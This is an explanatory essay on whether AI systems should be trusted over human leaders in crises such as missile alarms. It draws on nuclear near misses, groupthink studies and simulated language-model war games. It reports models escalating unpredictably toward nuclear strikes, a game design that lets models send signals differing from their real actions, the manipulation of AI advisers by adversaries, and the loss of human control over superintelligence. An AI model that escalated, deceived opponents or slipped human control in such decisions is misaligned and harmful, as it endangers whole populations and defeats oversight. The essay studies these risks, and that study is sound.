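# Should AI Be Trusted Over Human Leaders in High-Stakes Decisions?

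## What it would mean to trust an AI over a leader

High-stakes decisions, such as going to war, answering a missile alarm or closing borders in a pandemic, can cost many lives and are seldom reversible. In every state, a few people have the authority to make them, usually with little time and incomplete information. As artificial intelligence (AI) has improved, some writers have argued that AI systems would make these decisions better than presidents and generals. Others would keep AI well away from these decisions. Here, "leader" includes both the person with the authority and the advisers and officials who inform the decision and carry it out, because a president who answers a missile alarm relies on reports from radar crews and commanders.

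A missile alarm in the United States is the case that allows the least time. A Russian intercontinental missile takes roughly thirty minutes to reach the American mainland. In that time, warning crews must detect, check and report the launch, and the president, who needs nobody's consent, must choose a response. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates that the president has two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to rule out a false alarm and launch American missiles. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which published his timeline, has elsewhere quoted a more generous estimate of at most twelve minutes. Nobody can cancel the order once it has gone out. The president could fail to answer a real attack or could answer a false warning, as the Carnegie Endowment (2019) points out. Congress was worried enough about how little time the president has to ask for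 a study of ways to extend it, which Chambers, Warden and colleagues provided in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*.

Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that American policy also allows a president to wait and "ride out" an attack, since enough of the country's forces would survive to strike back. If the alarm was real, though, waiting would mean a nuclear explosion on American soil. So the president has to decide whether to believe the alarm, and then whether to act on that belief before the missiles land.

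Software could take over part of the job of judging whether a missile attack is under way. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a program that the arms maker Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Other systems could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or flag a failing sensor. But a real launch may not be an attack, and Agahi warns that AI systems may lack the political and military context needed to tell the difference. A Soviet officer relied partly on such context in 1983 when he correctly judged an alarm to be false.

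### Four arrangements

"Trusting an AI" with the alarm could mean any of four things, and arguments on both sides often slide from one to another.

- The AI advises. It estimates the chance that the alarm is false, or recommends a response, and the president decides.
- The AI's answer stands unless a person overrules it. The system classifies the alarm as false and the alert ends, unless the president objects within, say, sixty seconds.
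- The AI decides within set limits. People lay down in advance what the system may do (disperse the bombers, for instance, but never launch) and it acts without asking. This is a delegated decision.
- The AI governs. It settles the aims and the limits too: whether to keep nuclear weapons at all, what is worth a war, which risks the population should bear.

Engineers divide the same range more finely. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out ten levels. At level four, the computer recommends one option and the human can choose another. At level six, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time, and at level ten it acts with no human involved. Military writers use three terms, which the Arms Control Association explains in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. A person "in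 the loop" must select and authorise each target. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated action but need not approve it, and a "fully automated" weapon has no person in the loop. Neither set of terms covers an AI that governs, because both describe systems whose task someone else has set.

Evidence for one way of dividing decisions between a leader and an AI is not evidence for another. Suppose a trial found that commanders with an AI adviser recognised false alarms more often than commanders without one. That result would measure the commander and the AI together, including the times the commander rejected bad advice, so it would not show how the AI would have done alone. If the AI decides and a person can overrule it, that power works only if the person notices an error in time. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes Endsley's "automation conundrum", which holds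 that the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and to be able to take over. If an AI governed, its good record within limits that people chose would not show how well it would choose those limits itself.

Members of the public seem to draw similar distinctions. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But when asked how they would like their community's decisions handled, only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them, while 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Many of the people who think AI could make better decisions evidently do not want it to make them. The sample was young, urban and recruited online, so it does not represent world opinion. The World Economic Forum's *Would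 AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) gives an older and more quoted figure, reporting that a quarter of Europeans would prefer AI to make policy decisions instead of politicians. The two results cannot show a trend because the surveys asked different questions of different populations.

According to the Arms Control Association, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. These states have not agreed on definitions and are not holding talks on enforcement. AI's likely role in nuclear launches is therefore to advise, but a president who makes the final decision may still see only information that software has filtered. Dumbacher argues that the main danger of AI is false information reaching the people in command.

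### Language models, alignment and systems that do not yet exist

Nearly all recent studies of AI in crises test large language models. Developers train such a model to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its internal numbers when a prediction is off. They then train it further, often using people's ratings of its answers, to follow instructions and decline some requests. The model takes in text and produces text, but if connected to other software it can also act, for example by sending a message or moving a unit in a war game. Its judgement comes from training rather than a written list of rules, so developers find out how it responds to an alarm mainly by testing it.

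Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims, and respects the limits, that the people responsible for it intend. It is separate from ability. A model told to keep the peace might read a radar plot very well and still threaten a strike, or it might follow its instructions faithfully but misread the plot. The definition also leaves open whose intentions count, so a model perfectly aligned with a reckless ruler would carry out that ruler's reckless aims.

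Much of the case for handing power to AI concerns systems that nobody has built. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence as something far beyond that. Assuming that a system is wiser than any person already assumes that it would judge better than any person. Whether the system would be aligned, and whether anyone could check, remain open questions, and the paper counts the loss of human control over a superintelligence among the three great dangers of a race to build it. A language model's blunders in a simulation this year do not refute the claim about a future superintelligence, but the prospect of a superintelligence gives a president no reason to defer to today's models.

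Rendall and colleagues grant that delegating to AI systems short of superintelligence could make decisions more rational, but they also describe these systems' weaknesses. AI abilities advance unevenly, so a system may overlook things that people grasp by intuition. Training on human data gives AI systems human biases, and clever adversaries have repeatedly manipulated the most advanced models. Decision-makers who fail to recognise these weaknesses may rely on AI too heavily in a crisis.

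### What to compare with what

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised the "nirvana approach" to policy, which faults existing institutions for falling short of an ideal. He wanted to compare real alternatives instead, as Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) recounts. Both camps in the argument over AI make this mistake. Enthusiasts compare a tireless, impartial machine with the leaders behind the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961, while defenders of leaders compare a wise statesman with a chatbot's worst answer.

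In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) extend the comparison to public administration. They argue that human decisions suffer from weak memory, fatigue, prejudice and groupthink, so software should be judged by whether it works better than the people it would replace, not whether it is perfect. Their shorter essay in The Regulatory Review, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), adds the conditions that officials must be able to state the goal precisely, have relevant and current data, and confirm that the software improves on present practice. One of its examples is the American tax agency's backlog of up to 35 million returns. A tax agency can test a program on old returns whose correct treatment it already knows.

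A missile alarm meets those conditions only partly. Software that distinguishes missiles from other objects can be checked against past launches, though Dumbacher calls good training data for early warning a notable challenge. Software that chooses a response cannot be checked this way because, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* observes, no data on fighting nuclear wars exist. Coglianese and Lai's argument therefore strongly supports using AI to detect missiles but gives little support for letting it order a launch.

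A fair comparison sets a real AI and the people who own it against real leaders and the institutions they work within. Ownership matters because the people who control a model can change what it will do. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, the Trump administration pressed Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude, to remove safeguards that kept Claude out of fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk" and ordered Claude out of military systems. A test of Claude with the safeguards in place would not have shown how a version without them would behave. Institutions matter because cabinets, legislatures and courts stop some of leaders' bad decisions before they take effect. An American nuclear launch is the exception, because no one else has to approve the president's decision and the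 armed forces must carry out any legal order.

### The case for each

The case for AI starts with human weaknesses. People who answer alarms get tired and frightened, and leaders who start wars have reputations to protect and elections to win. An AI system has no career and needs no sleep, and it processes the fortieth alarm of a night the same way as the first. Developers can also run it through ten thousand simulated alarms in advance, find the ones it gets wrong, retrain it and run them all again. Voters cannot test a candidate this way, so a leader first faces a real alarm in office. If the tests are sound and the AI makes fewer fatal errors than people do, insisting on a human decision means accepting more deaths to keep a human in charge.

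The case for leaders starts from what people have at stake. A leader has lived among those who would die in a war, and may die with them. Fear looks different from this side. Payne has argued that AI lacks the embodied and emotional basis of human strategic judgement, "for better and for worse", as *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises his view, and dread of nuclear war is plausibly part of the better. Leaders also answer for what they do: voters and colleagues can remove them, courts can sometimes try them, and they know it. And they have a record. Nine countries hold nuclear weapons and none has used one in war since 1945, a restraint that scholars put down in part to what Dumbacher describes as a "nuclear taboo". Luck may have had a share in it. Still, no AI system has come through even one real nuclear crisis with the decision in its hands. (Some would add that the right to decide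 belongs to people however well a machine performs.)

In *Could robots do better than our current leaders?*, a 2018 article for general readers on the World Economic Forum's website, van der Wal imagined a "robogov" free of ideological tunnel vision and narcissism, with unlimited stamina and little susceptibility to corruption. He then raised three difficulties. Major policy decisions depend on information that is contested, morally ambiguous or partly hidden, and machine learning might be of little use with it. Access to the technology is unequal, and programmers may build in their own biases. Cyberattacks or computing errors could also do more harm than removing hot-headed people would prevent. He concluded that AI should be a tool to which leaders sometimes defer, much as football referees had begun to use video at that summer's World Cup. This role is mostly advisory, unlike that of the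 robogov he first imagined. The football comparison is also limited, because a referee can see from a replay where the ball was, but a president has no equivalent way to learn within three minutes what Moscow intends.

### Misjudgement and manipulation

Van der Wal's worry about cyberattacks points to a distinction that simple contests of judgement miss. Misjudgement is a bad decision that nobody else engineered. A leader's war of vanity belongs under it, and so does an error that comes from an AI's poor alignment. Manipulation means steering a decision-maker by deception, pressure, inducement or tampering, so that the decision serves the manipulator. A simple comparison adds up the two:

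expected loss = (chance of misjudgement × its cost) + (chance of successful manipulation × its cost)

Suppose a leader misjudges 5% of the time and is manipulated 1% of the time, while an AI misjudges 2% of the time and is manipulated 5% of the time. These figures are invented only to show how the sum works.

| | Leader | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Either failure costs 100 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| Misjudgement costs 100, manipulation 300 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 2 + 15 = 17 |

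The AI misjudges less than half as often and comes out behind in both rows. The better judge can be the worse choice.

It is reasonable to treat manipulation as worse than honest error because the attacker chooses the outcome. Computer security has long worked with this idea. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes the designer's problem as dealing with a machine that gives maliciously wrong answers at the most inconvenient moment. Schneier, in *Security Engineering*, contrasts the random faults that reliable software must survive with an adversary who causes the worst failure at the worst time. A missile alarm set off by an honest error might come on a quiet night, when a puzzled president would wait, but an attacker would send a forged alarm in the middle of a crisis.

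With other numbers, the AI is the better choice. At the invented rates, it reduces the expected harm from misjudgement by 3 points, but manipulation outweighs that advantage once its harm is set above 75. If the harm is set at 300, the AI is the better choice only when its chance of being manipulated is below 2%. The calculation also groups failing to answer a real attack with answering a false one, though the two errors do very different harm and a decision-maker can trade one against the other by being slower to believe alarms. It also treats the chance of manipulation as fixed for both machine and person, but attackers try more often when they have more to gain. An AI that only advises may attract few attempts, while the same system will attract many more if it has the power to act, so a rate that testers measured when it could only advise would be too low.

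## How human leaders have decided in crises

To compare leaders with AI systems, one needs some idea of how often leaders misjudge a crisis. For nuclear weapons the record is short and partly secret, and it consists mostly of near misses. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, collected thirteen of them, dating from 1962 to 2002, for Chatham House, a research institute in London. (Patricia Lewis, the lead author, is not the Lewis who timed the American president's decision.)

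*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House report, lists thirteen occasions when someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgement or misperception. It therefore leaves out accidents with the weapons themselves, and also the Berlin crisis of 1961, because the evidence suggested that the two sides were hedging against each other rather than misreading each other. Five of the cases arose from confrontations that were already escalating, and three from faults in American or Soviet warning systems. The other five arose from an undelivered message, a captured spy's code, a military exercise, a coup and a research rocket.

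*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House report, concluded that nuclear weapons are more likely to be used through error than most people had assumed. It also found that individuals had several times prevented this by using their own judgement, often against protocol or political guidance. The report calls this "prudent judgment", a practical wisdom that includes recognising what one does not know at the moment of decision.

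In some of the same thirteen cases, individuals added to the danger. An official's aide said decades later that during the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, the Israeli defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked for permission to prepare a nuclear demonstration. He raised it at the end of a meeting, after the chief of staff had left, and the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused. In 1999, while Indian and Pakistani forces fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir, Pakistan moved nuclear weapons out of storage. Its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, later said he had known nothing about this until President Clinton told him. A fair assessment of human judgement in crises has to include Dayan and the Pakistani generals as well as the people who held back.

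### Four near misses

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet navy sent four submarines with nuclear torpedoes towards Cuba. Their officers could fire these torpedoes without Moscow's permission if depth charges ruptured the hull or the submarine came under fire on the surface. The captain and the political officer had to agree on three of the submarines, while B-59 required the agreement of three senior officers. The United States told Moscow that its ships would drop practice depth charges to force submarines to the surface, but nobody passed the message on to the crews.

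When the charges hit B-59, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff and did not know whether a war had begun. He reportedly shouted that they would "blast them now" and go down with honour. Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer, persuaded him to wait for orders from Moscow, possibly with help from the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and the submarine surfaced.

The account of Savitsky's outburst comes from Vadim Orlov, who was on board and whose recollections appeared in a book forty years later. The outburst was not an order, and historians disagree about how close Savitsky came to giving one. Such scenes are harder to interpret because captains might have been acting partly for the political officer. Lewis and colleagues report that the captain of a sister ship, B-130, had his torpedoes readied mainly for show because he feared that the political officer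 would report him for reluctance.

Stanislav Petrov was covering a colleague's shift on 26 September 1983 at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were already very poor, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people aboard. Protocol required Petrov to report the attack at once, because the Soviet Union would have had only eight to ten minutes to retaliate.

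Petrov first checked the warning against readings from other satellites, which matched. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability grade, but according to Chatham House, this made him suspicious because he did not think the system could reach that grade in those conditions. Clouds ruled out a visual check, but radar had not confirmed any missiles, and Soviet doctrine expected a first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the equipment well, having spent weeks debugging its main computer. He reported a false alarm, then waited 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. Later assessments blamed sunlight reflecting onto a satellite's infrared sensors.

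How close this came to war depends on what Petrov's superiors would have done. Some researchers think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, whatever he decided. The generals also had reason to distrust the satellites, twelve of which had already failed. Chatham House adds that Soviet forces probably planned to retaliate only once an attack was under way, not on a warning alone. Lewis and colleagues accept that someone higher up might have reached Petrov's conclusion.

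Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November, NATO staffs held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which they rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in a war that had begun as a conventional one. Under a programme called Operation RYaN, Soviet intelligence officers were already looking for signs of a surprise attack, and Soviet planners thought an exercise might serve as cover for one. That year's exercise had new message formats, long radio silences and a move to an alternative headquarters. On 8 or 9 November Moscow wrongly told its intelligence officers in Western Europe that American bases had gone on alert. Soviet commanders raised the readiness of aircraft in Eastern Europe, moved missiles to launch sites and sent missile submarines under the Arctic ice.

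Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, noticed some of this activity. His commander, General Billy Minter, asked him whether American forces should raise their own readiness. Perroots thought the evidence was too thin and advised him to keep watching. Minter agreed, although standard procedure called for them to alert their superiors. The exercise ended and the Soviet forces stood down.

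Perroots later wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known the full scale of the Soviet alert. The American warning network had raised no alarm, which he attributed to a failure to get intercepted communications to the people who needed them. Better information might have led to a worse decision, because Minter would have had stronger grounds for an alert of his own, and Soviet officers would have seen that alert as confirmation of their fears. This case is a reason to doubt that an AI system would necessarily make crises safer by gathering and combining more intelligence.

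Historians disagree about Able Archer more than about the other three. General Andrian Danilevich, who worked in the Soviet General Staff headquarters at the time, denied that anyone there believed a strike was imminent. Soviet leaders hardly mention the exercise in their memoirs, and some of the troop movements may have been Soviet exercises that were already scheduled. But intelligence staff in the British defence ministry wrote in 1984 that the Russians seemed to have reacted in an unprecedented way.

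On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It was larger than earlier Norwegian research rockets, and on Russian radar it resembled an American submarine-launched missile. The Norwegian foreign ministry had written to neighbouring governments a month before, giving a range of launch dates and the expected landing areas, but the letter seems never to have reached the Russian radar crews. The crews reported a possible missile. Russian officers considered whether someone had fired it to blind their radars before a larger attack. In the usual account, President Boris Yeltsin received the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch and spoke by phone with the chief of the General Staff for several minutes, until they could see that the rocket would land outside Russia.

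Chatham House doubts this story more than Lewis and colleagues did. It is unclear when Yeltsin became involved, and several experts report a version in which his staff staged the briefcase scene the next day to show that his forces were ready. Relations with the United States were good at the time, and the two countries had agreed a year earlier to stop aiming missiles at each other.

Only Petrov and Perroots clearly departed from procedure in these four cases. Arkhipov could stop the torpedo because a rule required his consent, and the Russians in 1995 followed the rocket on radar until they could tell where it was heading. Software that followed the standing orders would have done well enough in 1995, but it would have relayed the warning that Petrov rejected. Its designers could have added a rule that five missiles are too few for a first strike, since Soviet officers already believed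 this, but Chatham House points out that programmers cannot foresee every such consideration.

### What an alarm is worth

Petrov said late in life that he had put the odds at 50/50. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what such a figure depends on:

chance of attack, given an alarm = (prior × detection rate) ÷ (prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

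The prior is the chance of an attack in a given hour, as estimated before anyone hears an alarm. Suppose that a detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 1,000 hours without an attack. These figures and the two priors below are invented. The table shows the results for ten million hours.

| | Prior of 1 in 100,000 | Prior of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with an attack | 100 | 100,000 |
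| Alarms during attacks | 99 | 99,000 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | about 1% | about 91% |

With the same error rates, the detector gives an alarm that is almost certainly false in one column and probably true in the other. Engineers can estimate those error rates from past launches and from nights without one. They cannot estimate the prior probability of an attack from past cases, because no country has ever launched a surprise nuclear missile attack. Petrov had to judge how likely the United States was to attack that night. A computer could do the arithmetic correctly, but it would also need a prior, which its designers could choose or it could estimate from the political situation. A Soviet designer in 1983 might well have chosen a high one. Reports from Operation RYaN exaggerated the signs of an American attack and led Moscow to ask for more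 reports.

Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles fits the formula too. Suppose that one real attack in fifty would begin with as few as five missiles, but that half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing only five then makes a real attack 25 times less likely relative to a false alarm. An estimated 50% chance of a real attack falls to about 4%, and a 91% chance to about 29%. These results depend on numbers that are also guesses. An enemy who knew that small attacks looked like false alarms could launch a small one.

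The four further launch reports should have added very little evidence of an attack, because if sunlight on a sensor causes one false report, it can easily cause five. At the invented rates, a single alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990. If the alarms were fully independent, two would raise the chance from 1 in 100,000 to about 91%, and five would bring it close to certainty. A program that multiplied the odds this way for each report would have made a serious mistake, and so would an officer who felt surer with every new one.

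Leaders also cannot decide what to do from a probability alone. A government whose forces could survive a first strike might reasonably wait even if the probability of an attack were 91%, but one that expected to lose its weapons or its leaders might not.

### Studies of slower decisions

Unlike Petrov, who had minutes, leaders in most international crises have days and a room full of advisers. The best-known account of how such groups fail is groupthink. Janis, a psychologist, used the word in *Group think* for what happens when members of a group become reluctant to criticise their leader's or colleagues' ideas, even in their own minds. They agree pleasantly on every important point and lose touch with reality. Janis thought that such groups could also become harsh towards outsiders and enemies.

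With two colleagues he tested whether poor procedure goes with poor results. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined how American presidents had handled 19 crises since the Second World War. They looked for seven symptoms of defective decision-making that Janis and Leon Mann had listed in 1977:

- the group considers too few alternatives
- it does not think through its objectives
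- it ignores major costs and risks of the option it prefers
- it searches poorly for information
- it favours information that supports its preference
- it never returns to options it rejected early
- it makes no detailed plans for carrying out the decision or for what might go wrong

Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected American interests and the level of international conflict. Crises with many symptoms tended to get worse ratings on both.

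A correlation between orderly decision-making and good outcomes could have other explanations. An easy crisis allows orderly meetings and may end well whatever leaders do. Historians also tend to look for blunders in disasters and forgive the same blunders in successes, so their accounts may make crises that ended badly look worse managed than they were.

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, criticized the study by Herek and colleagues through its best-documented case, the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that new evidence showed their sources to be incomplete. This evidence included transcripts of President Kennedy's meetings with his advisers, which Welch and Blight had introduced in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Welch questioned both the study's findings and its standards for judging a good process. The three researchers replied in the same issue of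 the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, which defended their work on that case.

One case out of 19 would probably not overturn the general pattern. But if researchers could be misled about the crisis with the fullest records, they could more easily be misled about the other 18. The criticism about standards is also serious, because better archives will not help a researcher who counts the wrong faults.

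Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, re-examined the same 19 crises and linked the errors to five conditions: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedure, an inflated view of the group, closed-mindedness, and pressure to agree. Janis had also expected similarity among members and recent group failures to lead to faulty decisions, but neither was associated with them.

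In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) studied 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993. They coded each decision from case studies and asked 21 foreign policy experts to rate the results. The group's structure and the way it handled information were significantly related to the outcome. Stress and shortage of time mattered very little. They extended the research to 39 cases in a 2010 book.

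The result about stress weakens one argument for AI, because an AI's freedom from stress matters little if stress does little harm to decisions of this kind. The result does not apply to missile alarms, though, where an officer has minutes to decide and may have no group to consult. Poor information handling is also still a problem, and an AI adviser might conceivably help with it.

Research on businesses gives a reason for caution about assuming that a better decision-making process leads to better results. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, studied 30 teams that faced impending crises in their organisations. The symptoms of defective decision-making did not significantly predict how well the teams performed. Signs of groupthink fell into two clusters, one of which was associated with better performance. These teams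 faced smaller stakes than cabinets do, but researchers could observe them without depending on historians.

Keller, Yang and James (2022), in *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises*, coded every American case in the International Crisis Behavior data set, a large collection of crises used for statistical research in political science. After allowing for circumstances such as the balance of power between the two sides, they found that the leader's traits, the organisation of the advisers and the political context helped explain how severe American violence was and how central it was to the response. This is good evidence that it matters who decides and with whose advice. The findings don't show which decisions were good, since severe violence is sometimes justified and restraint is sometimes a mistake.

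The studies moderately support the view that better decision-making procedures make good outcomes more likely. They cover mostly American decisions, and none randomly assigned presidents to good or bad procedures.

### July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is the standard example of leaders failing in a crisis, and lack of time was not the cause. Thirty-seven days passed between the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on 28 June 1914 and Britain's entry into the war on 4 August.

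On 5 July 1914, the German emperor, Wilhelm II, promised Austria-Hungary his support against Serbia at a lunch with its ambassador, before consulting his chancellor. He left for a cruise the next day. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia a harsh ultimatum on 23 July, and Serbia accepted most of it. When Wilhelm read the Serbian reply on 28 July, he thought it removed every reason for war, and he proposed that Austrian troops occupy Belgrade and stop there. His chancellor passed a weakened version of the proposal to Vienna late, after Austria-Hungary had declared war.

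Tsar Nicholas II of Russia also had second thoughts. He ordered a general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from Wilhelm, and gave way to his ministers and generals the next day by ordering it again. On 1 August Wilhelm wrongly believed that Britain would stay neutral if Germany left France alone, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that it could not be done. The year before, his staff had stopped preparing a plan for a war in the east alone.

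The July 1914 crisis shows several of Janis and Mann's symptoms, most clearly the lack of contingency plans. Emperors Wilhelm and Nicholas both hesitated, as Petrov did, but the officials around them wanted to go on, and armies were already moving to timetables. About nine million soldiers died in the war that followed.

Historians have long disagreed about who was responsible for the First World War. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders accepted the risk of a great war because it could serve their aims. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spread the responsibility among governments that did not grasp what they were bringing about. Better information and more careful meetings might have helped the leaders Clark describes avoid war, but the leaders Fischer describes would have used them to pursue the same aims more effectively. A perfectly obedient AI adviser would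 have helped them do so.

### What survivors can count

Historians can study the decisions of 1914 because most of Europe survived the war that followed. A full nuclear war might leave no one to study the decision that began it, so people who study nuclear near misses necessarily live in a world where none of them led to such a war.

Suppose a hundred worlds like this one each had thirteen nuclear crises. If every crisis had a 10% chance of ending in a war that destroyed civilisation, about 25 worlds would survive all thirteen. If the chance were 1%, about 88 would. Historians in every surviving world would find the same record of thirteen crises and no such war, so they could not infer the danger from that record alone. People may be reliable in such moments, or historians may see a run of sensible officers only because civilisation did not survive in the worlds with less sensible ones.

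Whether survival itself counts as evidence is disputed. Survival is about three and a half times as likely in the safer set of worlds as in the more dangerous set, so by the usual rules of probability it favours the lower risk. A sceptic would answer that nobody could have observed the alternative, so we learn little from having survived. But this problem arises only for the worst wars. If Savitsky had sunk one American ship with a nuclear torpedo and the fighting had stopped there, historians would know about it. No such limited use has happened since 1945, which is evidence of restraint.

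Thirteen successes in thirteen attempts are still weak evidence about failure rates, and would not be enough to certify an aircraft or an AI system. Even if we ignore the selection problem and treat the cases as alike and independent, which they were not, the record is compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a failure rate as high as one in five.

The list of cases may be unrepresentative. Lewis and colleagues warn that their cases could be a small part of the total, and that open governments such as the American and British ones look worse than secretive ones. They found no reported case in China. Missing cases could push the estimate in either direction. Hidden episodes in which a war nearly started would make leaders look less reliable. But Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel, suggested that false alarms were frequent, and every one that a crew calmly dismissed would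 count in people's favour.

Leaders' restraint in past crises may have come more from fear than from good judgement. George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, thought it remarkable that confrontations over Berlin, Korea, Cuba and elsewhere had all ended without a shooting war between American and Soviet forces, and he gave most of the credit to both sides' fear of starting a nuclear war. If he was right, a leader who reasons badly may still stop in time if he is frightened enough. We could then infer little from past restraint about how a decision-maker without fear would behave, however well it reasoned.

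### Improving leaders without AI

Much of this evidence supports a counterargument to the case for AI. If procedure affects results, governments can get better results by improving their procedure, without new technology. A president could introduce impartial chairing, methodical habits and protection for people who disagree, which would address most of the conditions that Schafer and Crichlow found behind faulty decisions.

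The American warning system shows that ordinary checks can work. On 9 November 1979 an exercise tape left in the system produced the signs of a Soviet attack. Officers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, compared the warning with data from separate radars and found that it was false. In 1980 NORAD changed its rules on how much evidence a warning needs. On 3 June of that year President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told in a night-time phone call that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. About a minute before he was going to call the president, he learned from a third call that no other warning system had detected anything. A failed computer chip had caused the false alarm. Nobody needed Petrov's intuition in either case, because the procedure made someone compare independent sources.

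Lewis and colleagues also recommend that governments take missiles off high alert, store warheads apart from missiles, and avoid large exercises when tension is high. They suggest involving more people in nuclear decisions, perhaps including a "nuclear jury" of elected representatives. Some of their own cases count against this last proposal, as they acknowledge. Petrov may have helped by keeping an alarm from his superiors, and a larger group is useful only if there is time to consult it.

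Advocates of AI can fairly point out that better procedure has limits. It depends on leaders wanting it, and those who most need criticism are often the least willing to invite it. Rules for running meetings won't help a president who has three minutes to decide. Even elaborate procedure can fail, as it did when American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was hiding banned weapons.

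The recommendation to lower the alert addresses those three minutes, and it would help whether a person or a machine judged the alarm. Another half hour would leave time for radar to confirm or contradict the satellites and for a call to the other capital. The judgment would then depend much less on what anyone believed beforehand.

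## How AI models decide in simulated crises

No government has let an AI system decide a nuclear crisis, so researchers use simulated crises to study how one might act. They describe a confrontation to a large language model, list its possible moves and record which one it picks. They can run many of these simulations quickly without endangering anyone. But the designer of a simulation also decides what counts as winning, how urgent the briefing sounds and which compromises are available, and these choices can change the results as much as switching models does.

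### The experiments of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a game that later researchers have reused and disputed. Eight copies of one model each led an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and another model summarized the consequences for the next day. The researchers tested five models in scenarios that began with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, report that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and that no pattern predicted when. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and was the only one whose developer had not trained it on people's ratings of its answers.

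In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared AI models with human experts. Teams drawn from 214 national-security experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options, and models then simulated teams in the same crisis. The experts and models broadly agreed but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The models' choices hardly changed when the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths". Later papers sometimes cite this result as showing, without qualification, that models are more aggressive than experts, which is a stronger claim than Lamparth and colleagues made.

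Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies. Experiments on newer models support the findings that models differ widely and that their behavior depends on the scenario. The experiments do not support a general rule that models escalate, because one newer model held back in some games until it lost.

### A tournament between three models

*AI Arms and Influence* describes the most elaborate of the newer games. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. State Alpha had better technology and more nuclear warheads (1,944 to 347), while State Beta had more army divisions (140 to 16). Payne based the two states loosely on the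 United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

Every turn followed the same sequence:

1. Each model reflected on the situation, on how far it could believe its opponent, and on its own skill at judging such things.
2. It forecast the opponent's next move and stated how confident it was.
3. It chose a public signal of what it would do and, separately, a real action. The two did not have to match.
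4. The program revealed both actions at once and moved territory towards the side that had escalated further.

Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did. A five-point lead in territory ended the game as a knockout.

The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30, eight of which were concessions. They saw only descriptions in words, but Payne gave each action a number so that he could analyse the results. These are some of them:

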